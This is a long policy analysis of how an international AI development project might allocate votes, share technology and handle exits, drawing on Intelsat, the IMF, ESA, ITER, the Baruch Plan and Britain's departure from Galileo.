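By the 1980s the American share in Intelsat had fallen to roughly a quarter. The shares changed as other countries made more calls, so nobody had to negotiate each step of the decline. At the IMF, a similar shift would need repeated votes in which the United States would have a veto.

Intelsat is encouraging evidence for a lagging state, since the United States gave up control despite its lead. But the United States wanted one global network, and a satellite link between New York and Paris needs an antenna and a telephone company at both ends. Other governments could refuse to connect or build their own regional networks. An American AI model can operate in the United States without a foreign partner, though its developer may want foreign customers.

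The United States also had influence beyond its votes. In 1974 it launched Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only on condition that its owners not use it commercially. The Europeans had better terms inside Intelsat by then, but they still lacked a suitable rocket. Control of chips could give a state similar influence in an AI project.

### Who could decide in Forethought's project

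Forethought proposes a 52% voting share for the United States, close to the 50.6% floor on the American share in Intelsat in 1964. The eight other founders would get 15%, and later buyers 23%. Forethought admits that this split under-represents most of the world's population, but it doubts that the United States would accept less influence.

On questions that need a simple majority, the other members could not outvote the United States even if they voted together. Decisions that need wider consent include those on values, releases, deployment, which company to hire, whether to hand over intellectual property, whom to exclude and how to amend the treaty. The size and timing of training runs are not listed, so the United States could apparently decide alone how fast to scale up, within a safety policy that members would have to approve by a supermajority.

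Forethought's draft treaty is looser than its main proposal for these decisions. It requires two-thirds of the votes but drops the separate requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree, so four founders would lose their guaranteed power to block a decision. The United States would have a veto under either version, because the other members have at most 48% of the votes.

The rule also doesn't specify which equity counts toward the two-thirds. Companies that buy equity get no votes, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit only for members, so states in good standing presumably get none either. Suppose the project has just opened and nobody has bought any of the 23%. If the rule requires two-thirds of the equity that carries votes, the United States has 52 of 67 points, or 78%, and meets the requirement alone. If it requires two-thirds of all equity, the nine founders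 together have just enough, with 67%, so any one of them could block a decision, assuming the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes. A junior partner should want this sentence of the treaty clarified before it negotiates for more equity.

### Measuring power instead of votes

In 1954 the economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure such differences. In their model, members agree to a proposal one at a time, and the pivotal member is the one whose votes carry it. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the proportion of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

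For example, suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs more than 50 to pass. A can pass it with either of the others, but B and C cannot pass it without A. The three can vote in six possible orders, and A is pivotal in four, B in one and C in one. A therefore has 67% of the power, and B and C have about 17% each, although B has 49 times as many votes as C.

Raising the threshold to 85 makes A and B equally powerful, because both must agree and C no longer matters. Under unanimity, all three would be equal. A higher threshold gives more members the power to block, but it makes it harder for the largest one to get what it wants. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites work by Leech showing a similar effect at the IMF, where American power is much greater than the country's share of votes but declines steeply as the required majority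 rises. The 85% rule protects the United States from unwelcome changes but makes it harder for Washington to push through its own.

The founder rule would have a similar effect in Forethought's project before any later members join. If only votes actually held count towards the two-thirds threshold, a major decision would need the United States and at least five of the eight other founders. The United States would have 78% of the votes but 44% of the power. Each other founder would have 2.8% of the votes and 6.9% of the power.

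Suppose China buys the whole 23%. The table shows each member's index for major decisions, again assuming that the eight smaller founders have equal stakes and that states in good standing have no votes.

| Rule for major decisions | United States | China | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes held, and two-thirds of founders | 44% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Two-thirds of all equity, and two-thirds of founders | 34% | 23% | 5.3% |
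| Two-thirds of votes held | 61% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Two-thirds of all equity | 51% | 40% | 1.1% |

In the first row, China pays for 23% of the project and gets no power over it. The United States and any five other founders already have enough votes, and China cannot take the place of a missing founder. In the last row, China's stake is the same, but it has almost as much power as the United States, which would need either China or all eight allies to pass anything.

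The founder rule that protects Canada and the Netherlands from the United States also protects them from being outvoted by the United States and China together. An American president who wanted China inside but without influence would choose the founder rule. China's negotiators can see this too, and would probably demand founder status or a different threshold.

These percentages assume that every order of agreement is equally likely. In practice, allies often vote together, and the United States could offer one of them a trade deal in return for its support. Another common measure, the Banzhaf index, counts how many winning coalitions would fail if a given member left. By this measure, American power is 25% rather than 44% in the founders-only case. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the zeros and the vetoes, which do not depend on the choice of index.

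Access to the models need not follow the votes either. Forethought would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. It suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which can divide a key into pieces so that any six can rebuild it but five give no information about it. Every founder would count equally for this purpose, so six allies could technically unlock the weights without the United States, even though they could never win a vote to release them. Forethought also proposes kill switches, which it concedes the United States might not accept, and the United States could raise the same objection to equal control of the keys.

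### What an AI quota could count

Forethought chose its percentages for political reasons rather than by formula. A formula would look more neutral, but the people who write one usually know what result they need. In 1943 Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury asked a young economist, Raymond Mikesell, to devise the first formula for IMF quotas. Mikesell later recalled that White told him roughly what the results should be: about $2.9 billion for the United States, half that for Britain, and somewhat less for the Soviet Union and China. Mikesell tried different weights until he got close.

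In an AI project, voting shares would depend heavily on what is counted. The compute figures below are estimates by Abecassis and colleagues, and the others are rough shares of world totals.

| Basis for votes | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% | 18% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 5% |

Equal weights for compute and GDP would give the United States 50.5%, just enough to control ordinary decisions. If the formula used only compute and population, compute would need about 68% of the weight for the United States to reach Forethought's 52%. China would then have about 16%, and India, with almost a fifth of the world's people, would have more votes than the EU.

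Basing votes on compute would suit the United States best, and there is a fair argument for it, since a project without American data centres would have little to govern. But it would reward governments for building as many data centres as possible before joining, when joining is partly meant to stop a race. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi counts for the United States or the United Arab Emirates. They would need reliable figures too, and outside researchers cannot count all the large computing clusters. The IMF, by comparison, wants its formula to use timely, high-quality and widely available data. Giving votes only for compute that members hand over to the project would avoid most of these difficulties.

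Money is easier to count, but a rule based on investment favours rich countries and those with large state funds, so the Emirates might buy more votes than India. It also lets a determined rival buy in, which is presumably why Forethought limits how much later members can have. If the eight allied founders divided their 15% in proportion to their IMF quotas, Japan would have about 4.1% of the project's equity, Australia 0.9% and New Zealand 0.2%. Forethought's board has seats only for countries with more than 1% of the investment, so Australia and New Zealand would have no seat once investors had bought all the available equity, although both would still count among the nine founders.

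Basing votes on talent would help countries that train researchers, but only if the formula counted researchers by where they came from. If it counted them by where they worked, the United States would get credit for many people in California who studied in India, China or Canada. A government could also inflate its score by changing who qualifies as an AI researcher. Paying for talent would probably work better than basing votes on it.

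Allocating votes by population has the strongest democratic justification, because a superintelligence would affect everyone, including people in countries with no data centres. But it would give the United States only about one vote in 25, which no American government is likely to accept for decisions about its own companies' technology. CERN goes further by giving each member state one vote regardless of size. Forethought uses population only to divide some of the profits among states in good standing.

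An IMF quota sets a member's payments, votes and access to loans together, so an argument about one becomes an argument about all three. An AI project could set payments, votes and access separately, charging members according to GDP, giving them votes according to the compute or money they contribute, and dividing access to the models according to population. India might accept few votes if it were sure of cheap access for its people, and the United States might share access more readily than control.

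Members could also agree in advance on how votes will change. If they recalculated shares every year from their use of the project's models, as Intelsat did with satellites, a lagging state could gain votes without the leader's consent. The United States would probably insist on a minimum share, as it did in 1964. A minimum of 50% would let it control ordinary decisions permanently, while at 34% it could still block any decision that needed two-thirds but would need partners for everything else. That difference could matter more to a country like Canada or Japan than a larger initial share.

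## Contributions, fair return and technology leakage

A shared project would teach its members how to build advanced AI, which gives a lagging state a good reason to join and the leader a good reason to keep it out. Petropoulos and colleagues expect scientists and engineers to take techniques from their proposed European "CERN for AI" back to their home institutions, and they count this as a benefit. An American security official might see the same transfer of techniques as the main risk of a joint project.

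Suppose a project is worth 10 to the leader, before counting what its partner learns. The learning is worth 15 to the partner but costs the leader 30, because it brings a rival closer. Even if the partner paid the full 15, the leader would be 5 worse off and would refuse. If the partner were an ally, the same learning might cost the leader only 5, and the leader could accept without any payment.

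### How knowledge gets out

Model weights are probably the easiest thing to protect, because the files are so large. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 670 gigabytes, so copying them over the network would take 11 weeks if the project's data centre could send out only 100 kilobytes a second. That limit would be workable for a research site but not for a service with millions of users. The weights would also fit on a portable drive, so a project has to control physical access to the machines. Thieves have other routes too, and in 2024 RAND researchers counted 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights.

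Code and written methods fit in small files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that connects them. Prosecutors said he had pasted the material into a notes program and saved it as PDFs. A project can limit who sees which files and record who opens them, but engineers solve problems more slowly when they see less of each other's work.

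Technology can also leak through suppliers. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium-enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He went home with centrifuge designs and a list of companies that made the parts, and Pakistan used them to build its own enrichment plant. An AI project's chip designers, cooling engineers and data-labelling firms would each know part of how it worked, and most would have other customers.

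Technology leakage is hardest to prevent when it happens through staff who return home. A project can hire people permanently instead of borrowing them from governments for two years, and it can make them wait before joining a competitor, but they will still remember which experiments failed. Permanent hiring would also deny a lagging state much of what it hoped to gain by sending staff.

### Fair return at the European Space Agency

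Governments usually want work for their own companies as well as knowledge. The European Space Agency (ESA) promises them this through fair return, a rule that gives a member's companies contracts in proportion to what the member pays. JAXA's *Annex V*, a copy of the relevant part of ESA's convention on a Japanese space agency website, sets out the calculation:

Return coefficient = country's share of contracts awarded to members / country's share of contributions

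If Belgium pays 5% of the contributions and its companies win 4% of the contracts, its coefficient is 0.8, compared with an ideal of 1. ESA first weights the contracts by their technological interest, so that a country cannot end up with only low-technology work such as pouring concrete. If concrete counted at a quarter of its price, a €40 million concrete contract would add as much to Belgium's return as €10 million of engine design counted at full price.

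Under the convention, formal reviews take place every three years, and the minimum coefficient cannot be lower than 0.8. If a country falls below the minimum, the director general has a year to correct the shortfall within the normal contracting rules. After that, correcting it takes priority over those rules.

ESA also calculates returns for each programme, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortage in another. About 80% of members' funding goes to optional programmes, which each country supports according to its interest. ESA sometimes restricts bidding to companies from particular countries, and it audits companies, especially subsidiaries, to check their nationality. An AI project would need similar audits to decide whether, say, Google DeepMind's work in London counted as British.

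In practice, members' return ratio is between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"*. That seems to be enough to keep them paying. ESA has grown from 10 founding members to 23, and in November 2025 they pledged €22.3 billion, 31% more than in 2022, according to its director general (Aschbacher, 2025, *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*). The recent increase probably has more to do with the war in Ukraine and doubts about American reliability than with the return rule, which dates from 1975. But *Rapport d'information sur l'avenir du projet spatial européen après Ariane 6* (Le Grip and Mazaury, 2026), by two French members of parliament who want to loosen the rule, still credits it with bringing many countries into the common programme.

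Fair return may also make equal votes easier to accept. Germany and Denmark each have one vote on ESA's council, although Germany pays far more. German companies also get far more of the work, so the German government needs extra votes less to protect its money.

Fair return adds most to costs when one country's companies are much stronger than the others'. French companies have 35% of the jobs in Europe's space industry, while France makes 20% of the contributions to ESA. If contracts followed existing jobs, France's coefficient would be 1.75, and fair return would move 15% of the work to other countries. If the replacement companies charged a fifth more, the programme would cost 3% more, which seems tolerable. Le Grip and Mazaury worry more about delay and countries duplicating each other's skills than about higher prices.

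French critics blame the rule for delays to Ariane 6, Europe's heavy rocket, whose first flight came four years late. The head of CNES, the French space agency, blamed both the rule and a complex governance structure, according to European Spaceflight's *CNES Boss on Damage Control for ArianeGroup on Ariane 6 Failures*. Governments have agreed to support the rocket with up to €340 million a year from 2026 to 2030, according to CNES's *Space Summit*. It is hard to say how much of this is due to fair return, since SpaceX's reusable rockets would have undercut Ariane 6 anyway. The French critics also have an interest in ending the rule, because French companies would win more work without it. But the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the Italian former head of the European Central Bank, also called for ESA to drop the rule. Still, Europe once won about 40% of the world market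 for heavy launchers and satellites under the same rule, so the rule does not make success impossible.

ESA is now trying a looser version of its geographic return rules, called "fair contribution", in a competition for new rockets. Companies choose their partners, and governments then adjust their payments to match where the work went. De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* reports that some people in the industry doubt governments will go along with it. A finance minister who has to pay more because a national company won more work may well ask why the company's customers aren't paying.

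### ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, goes further than ESA, because its members contribute mostly by making the parts. The European Union covers 5/11 of the construction cost, about 45%, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover 1/11 each. Once the reactor is running, Europe's share will fall to 34%, the United States and Japan will pay 13% each, and the other four will pay 10% each.

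ITER's members give each part of the reactor a fixed value in a special unit of account. If they value a magnet at 100 units, Japan gets credit for 100 however much it spends making it. Members therefore don't have to argue over each other's bills, but they can pay very different amounts for the same share. In 2016 the US Department of Energy expected to spend $3.2 billion by the time the reactor first ran, while ITER's own estimates implied an American share of at most $2.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *The US should remain in the ITER project for now* (2016).

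When members contribute components instead of cash, several countries can learn to make the same difficult part. ITER's vacuum vessel has nine sectors, of which Europe made five and South Korea four. In 2022 ITER disclosed that the edges of three sectors were too far from their specified shape to be welded, and engineers had to repair them. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that Europe finished its last sector this October.

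ITER's *Intellectual property* rules also require members to license the inventions they make for the project and, under certain conditions, relevant ones they already had. The terms depend on whether the licensee wants the invention for public fusion research, commercial fusion or something else. The American project office sums up the bargain in the title of *~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science*.

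ITER has taken much longer and cost much more than its members expected. The original plan was construction by 2016 and first experiments in 2020, for $10 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*. In 2016 ITER delayed full operation to 2035, and in 2024 to 2039, adding $5.2 billion to the cost each time. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 European auditors put the cost of Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. Assembly has recently gone better, and in July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine sector modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

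The United States left ITER in 1998, during the design phase, over the projected cost and the management. The other members redesigned the reactor, and its estimated cost fell from $10 billion to $5 billion. AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) records the American return in January 2003. The US government then expected to pay about $500 million, according to Physics Today's *US plans to rejoin ITER collaboration*. Its 2016 estimate was more than six times as high, partly because of inflation. China and South Korea had joined by 2003, and India followed in 2005.

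When the United States rejoined ITER, the project had become cheaper and had survived without it. The country had no good alternative, because studying fusion at this scale outside ITER would have meant building its own reactor. Since then it has remained a member but often not paid in full. AIP reports that it made no cash contribution to ITER's running costs in fiscal years 2016 and 2017 and owed $65 million for those years. Leaving again would also be expensive, because a member that withdraws still owes its share of construction. By one official estimate, this could cost the United States more than $2 billion.

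Supplying parts can also make a member hard to remove. Russia shipped a large ring-shaped magnet to the ITER fusion site in late 2022, months after it invaded Ukraine. Euronews reported in September 2026 that Russia still had a role in the project despite EU sanctions (*Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion*).

### Dividing the work of an AI project

Governments could make much of their contribution to an AI project in kind, as chips, electricity, buildings, data and staff. An hour on a particular chip would make a good unit of account, provided the project reduced the credit for each hour as faster chips appeared. Otherwise members would have an incentive to contribute their oldest machines. Norway could use its cheap hydropower to earn the same credit as Germany for less money, as ITER's members can by making parts cheaply.

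Fair return would work less well for an AI project. Petropoulos and colleagues expect about €25 billion of their project's €30–35 billion to go on data centres, and much of that would go to Nvidia. ESA's formula counts only contracts that go to members. If a €30 billion project spent half its money on American chips and Italy paid €3 billion, Italian companies would get only €1.5 billion, even with a perfect return coefficient of 1. If the United States were a member, Nvidia's sales would count as American work, and the other members would struggle to get their shares.

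A training run is also much harder to divide than a reactor. Korean and European factories could work on separate sectors of ITER's vessel from the same drawings. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly adjust one set of weights, so no part of the finished model can be attributed to one country. The chips can be in several countries, but the people choosing the data and the training method need to work closely together, and they may change their plans every day. Members could more easily divide up the collection of data, the testing of finished models and their adaptation to particular languages or industries. ESA's three-yearly reviews would be too slow for the core team, which might train several generations of models between one review and the next.

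The two-track plan by Petropoulos and colleagues would give more countries work without splitting up the main team, since only sensitive research has to stay in-house. But most of those countries would get the less valuable work. ESA weights contracts by technological interest because its members want the work they learn most from, and in an AI project a leader would most want to protect that same work. Strict fair return would therefore guarantee that some sensitive technology leaked to every member.

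Sharing results is easier at ITER than it would be in an AI project, because a country that has all the drawings still needs many years and billions of euros to build a reactor. A country with a copy of a model's weights already has the product, and needs far fewer chips to run it than to train it. Contributing 9% of the cost and receiving 100% of the technology would therefore appeal to a junior member, but the leader would fear giving away its technology on those terms.

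### What to share and what to keep

The project could run a model in its own data centre and let members query it without giving them the weights. A lagging state could then use the model in its hospitals and ministries but would learn little about how to train one. It would also depend on whoever controlled the system for changes and continued service, as states that buy the F-35 without its source code do. Dividing encrypted weights among the members could reduce that dependence.

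Petropoulos and colleagues would make access to each model depend on how dangerous it is. The project would publish the weights of its early models, license those of riskier ones to approved companies, and offer the most dangerous only as a hosted service. A lagging state's access would therefore narrow as the models became more valuable. Full members would pay substantially more than partial members and get votes and access to the most secure work, while partial members would get access only to less sensitive research and cloud-hosted products. The project could expel a member for passing on technology without permission, although the member would keep what it had learned.

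| Option | What a lagging state gets | What it costs the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Access without weights | Use of the best models, but little skill in making them | Little know-how, though users can train on the answers |
| Tiered membership | Cheaper entry and some research, with no vote in the lower tier | Less money and goodwill from countries it keeps in the lower tier |
| Separate secure teams | Experience for the few nationals who pass vetting | Slower work, and some risk from everyone it admits |
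| Published safety research | Safer models, whether or not it joins | Any findings that also make models more capable |

Published safety research can help a rival in unexpected ways, even though sharing it looks like the smallest concession. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human preferences, partly as safety research. The method later helped turn language models into useful chatbots, including ChatGPT. Publication also gives states no reason to pay for membership, since non-members can read the research too.

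Access to the models without their weights, plus a few places on the secure team, might be a good deal for a middle power. The country would get a service it could not afford to build and a handful of people who understood it. China already has such a service and thousands of such people, so it would learn much only from the most sensitive work.

### Ideas that escape anyway

In the earlier example, suppose that 60% of the knowledge would reach the rival even without the project. The rival would then gain learning worth only 6 from the project, and the leader would lose 12. The leader's other gains are worth 10, so any payment between 2 and 6 from the rival to the leader would now make both better off.

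Recent AI methods have spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without publishing its training method or showing users its full reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, publishing the model's weights and a paper explaining how it was trained. R1 did about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had probably been working on the idea for at least a year before releasing the preview, so secrecy seems to have given it a longer lead than the four months between the two releases.

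Distillation spreads abilities even faster. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to teach smaller open models to reason. In early 2025 a team that included Stanford researchers improved an open Chinese model with 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The open model was already strong in mathematics, so this result doesn't show that a frontier system can be built that quickly.

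Distillation also gets around a refusal to share weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the accusation, but most developers that sell access to a model face the same problem. A shared project could limit how many questions each member asked and look for suspicious patterns, though this would be harder if the suspect were a government with a seat on the project's board.

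Mozilla estimates that Chinese open models are four months behind, which suggests that many secrets do not stay secret for long. The warning that a crackdown on distillation, together with export controls, could widen the gap to nine months suggests that some of this spread can be prevented. If American companies prevented it, a joint project would become a more important source of leaks, and Washington would have more reason to keep China out.

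Open models also weaken a lagging state's reason to join. A government that can download a good model and read how its developers trained it has less need to contribute to a shared project in order to learn. But open models don't give it practical experience of large training runs or the chips for them. Distillation doesn't provide these either, and although it lets a follower imitate an existing model, the follower still has to wait for the leader to build the next one.

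A project could therefore publish its ordinary training methods after a delay. If outsiders typically worked them out in four months, publishing them after six would give away little, and returning staff would take fewer secrets home. The right delay would depend on the speed of research. Once AI systems did most of that research, several generations of models might appear within four months, and a leading state that had been willing to let engineers go home might want to stop them.

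## Exit options and the problem of broken promises

Joining a shared project is less risky for a state that can easily leave it. But its partners can leave just as easily, and they may take the technology with them.

Suppose Canada expects a benefit of 30 units if it stays out of an American-led project, and thinks membership is equally likely to be worth 50 or 5. If it could never leave, membership would be worth 27.5 on average, so it would refuse. If it could leave a bad project after a year and lose 4 units by doing so, a bad project would leave it with 26. The average would rise to 38, and it would join. But the United States might also leave, taking the best models and reducing Canada's benefit to 10. Canada should then join only if it thinks the chance of this is below about 29%.

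Easy exit also worries the United States, because a rival could join just to learn and then leave. Each government would like to be free to leave while its partners have to stay, but rules strict enough to hold the partners may deter a nervous government from joining.

### Why the host might seize the project

A state that hosts the data centres can do more damage by taking over the project than by leaving it. Suppose the United States is entitled to 52% of the project's value, and that it would lose money, chips and goodwill worth 20 units by seizing the rest. While the project is worth 10 units, seizure would gain it only 4.8. Once the project is worth more than about 42 units, the gain would exceed the loss. The loss would probably shrink too, because a state close to superintelligence would need its partners less and have less to fear from their anger.

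The partners can foresee that the host might seize the project. If they expect a seizure in 2031, they have little reason to pay in 2030. If the host expects the payments to stop in 2030, it has a reason to seize the project in 2029. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier year implies that the project never starts. In practice nobody would know the date, so the project might run for years, but its members would grow more suspicious as its models improved.

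A seizure could also be orderly. A president could declare an emergency, suspend foreign engineers' access and promise to restore it later. Congress ended Britain's access to American atomic secrets with an ordinary law, the McMahon Act.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand atomic development over to an international body. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the offer on 14 June. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech.

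Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives or run plants that made dangerous amounts of bomb material. It would also control the world's uranium and thorium. Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, partly so that its staff would recognise misuse. MAGIC would give its laboratory a similar monopoly over advanced AI.

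Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority all its production know-how only after adequate controls and punishments were in place and working. States would first agree on the Authority's powers and on penalties for violations such as seizing one of its plants. Control would then take effect in stages. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that the plan insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

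Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order.

| | Baruch's proposal | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up controls and survey raw materials | Ban atomic weapons |
| When the US gives up its bombs | Once the controls work, with no fixed date | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | National governments |
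| Who punishes violators | Other members, with no veto | Each state under its own laws, and the Security Council with its veto |

Gromyko's terms would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own. American troops were leaving Europe, and Washington saw the bomb as protection against the Soviet army there, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled that the proposal tended to "obscure the basic issue, which is inspection".

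Baruch's terms were just as alarming to Moscow. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining leverage was that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking Moscow to reveal both before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have abandoned the process halfway with its arsenal intact and a good idea of where the Soviet uranium was.

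The Soviet Union would also have had to admit foreign inspectors and managers. Gromyko complained that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would probably also have given them information useful for planning a war against the Soviet Union.

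The two sides argued most about the veto. As one of five countries with a veto in the Security Council, the Soviet Union could have blocked its own punishment. Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Wallace replied that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of the Council's decision. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction was the threat of war. For the same reason, a vote to punish the United States for seizing an AI project would achieve little unless the other members could hurt the country.

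On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still veto the proposals in the Security Council, and they went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Better sequencing might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for international inspection bodies, but this doesn't mean he wanted a deal. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. By mid-1946 the Americans had largely lost hope as well, and both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

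Two governments that wanted a shared AI project could reduce the risk of broken promises by taking smaller steps. The United States and China could each open one data centre to the other, check what they found, and then open the next. Neither would lose much if the other stopped. The last steps would be the hardest, because by then each would be giving up its best models and its ability to start again.

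### Britain and Galileo

When Britain left Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, it lost access and money. Galileo has an open signal for the public and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for governments and armed forces. EU Reporter's *#Brexit satellite disruption to cost UK £1 billion per day* (2020) puts Britain's investment at £1.2 billion. British companies also helped build the satellites' payloads, the ground controls and the encrypted service's software.

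After voting to leave the EU, Britain asked to stay in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation programme. The UK government's *Technical Note* of May 2018 accepted a smaller role in running it. But Britain wanted guaranteed access to the encrypted signal, the right to make security modules for receivers, and enough information to check the system for itself. It warned that shutting out British companies could delay Galileo by up to three years and cost up to €1 billion. It also offered to keep hosting sensor stations on the Falkland Islands and Ascension Island.

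None of this changed the EU's position, and Britain did not get its money back. It had already agreed in December 2017 to leave the satellites and other space assets out of its financial settlement, on the understanding, according to the UK government, that it would keep full access.

Most EU rules were supposed to apply to Britain until the end of 2020, but the withdrawal agreement allowed an exception. The European Commission used it on 2 October to end British participation in Galileo's encrypted service early. The UK Space Agency's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Public Regulated Service (Galileo) (Revocation) Regulations 2022* (2022) records that this also ended any British licences to use the service.

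Leaving the EU did not have to shut Britain out of Galileo's encrypted signal. The University of Leicester cites Norway as a non-EU country that can get the signal by paying and accepting the security rules. Britain wanted more than a customer's access because it did not want its armed forces to depend on a system it could not inspect. A member of an AI project might likewise have to choose between using a model it cannot inspect and not using it.

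Britain struggled to replace what it had lost. It pledged £92 million to study a system of its own, according to *U.K. Says Disruption to Satellite Navigation Would Cost Billions*, but in 2020 it dropped the idea of a full rival to Galileo. The UK government's *UK Space Strategy* (2026) instead combines space and ground systems. An extract in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026) lists £248 million for a national timing centre, £71 million for a radio navigation network and £205 million for quantum research. This spending is meant to reduce Britain's dependence on all satellite navigation, so only part of it can count as a cost of leaving Galileo.

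Britain could at least fall back on America's GPS. A state that left the only project building frontier AI might have no friendly alternative.

### Protecting the data centres and the weights

Spreading data centres across several countries would deter a host from seizing the project, because it would get only some of the chips, but this would deter a small host more than it would deter the United States. If the data centres Forethought proposes were big enough for training runs three to ten times the size of the biggest otherwise expected, the American half alone could support a run 1.5 to 5 times the size of the biggest otherwise expected. Running a finished model would take even fewer chips.

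The 1946 report on which Baruch based his plan proposed a similar "strategic balance" of atomic plants, so that no state would be defenceless if the Authority collapsed. Baruch kept the idea of spreading the plants but warned that a state that seized one might need only 12 months to make a bomb, while a state starting from scratch might need several years. Each AI data centre would likewise give its host a head start if the project broke up.

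Shared kill switches could stop a host from using chips it had seized. But the host's engineers would control the building and could cut the line that carried the shutdown signal. Designers could counter this with chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission to continue, so that cutting the line would shut them down. The host's best response would be to copy the weights first and run the model on other chips.

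Giving every founder a switch also makes accidents and blackmail more likely. If each of nine founders had an independent 1% chance per year of using its switch by mistake or under pressure, the annual chance of a shutdown would be almost 9%. Requiring three founders to act together would reduce that chance to below 0.01%. But the United States could then keep the chips running by winning over or intimidating six of its eight partners, rather than all eight.

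Encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders is meant to stop one member from taking the finished model. This should work well for a model in storage, but a model in use is harder to protect because the chips need its weights in a form they can calculate with. Some chips can shield data even from the owner of the machine, but a government with physical possession and skilled engineers might get around this. Forethought proposes the measure only "if technically feasible". Encryption also can't stop the host's engineers from using what they know to train a replacement.

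### Making departure fairer

Interim treaties with fixed renegotiation dates discourage a leader from making early advantages permanent, and they helped Europeans accept Intelsat's first terms. The default if talks fail matters more than the date. If the old terms continue, the United States can keep its majority by refusing to agree to new ones. If the treaty expires, the state with the most data centres on its soil is in the strongest position. Forethought would allow up to five years after AGI for a permanent settlement, by which time a host might already have seized the project. Renegotiating before each large training run would help junior members more, because the project would still need their money.

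A notice period discourages sudden departures and gives the remaining members time to prepare. A year's notice would also give the departing member another year to learn from the project, unless the others excluded it immediately, as the EU partly did to Britain. A determined state can also ignore the rule. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but in January 2003 North Korea said it would leave the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

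A right to be bought out would discourage the other members from expelling a state to take its stake, but the price is hard to set. If Canada had paid $19 billion for 1.9% of a project now worth $10 trillion, its stake would be worth $190 billion. The other members would gain $171 billion by expelling it if they only had to refund what it had paid. Requiring them to pay the market price would remove that incentive, but nobody could easily value a project on the verge of superintelligence. The members might also refuse to pay, and Canada could do little to make them.

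Financial penalties discourage both cheating and early exit. ITER, which the United States left and later rejoined, makes a departing member pay its share of construction. An AI project could go further by holding members' deposits in a neutral country. But if the United States held a 52% share of a $10 trillion project, it would gain up to $4.8 trillion by seizing the rest. Its deposit would have to be about that large to deter a seizure, and it would never agree to that.

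### Barrett's result

If no court can enforce a treaty against a powerful state, the treaty lasts only if each member prefers staying to leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can do little better than no cooperation at all.

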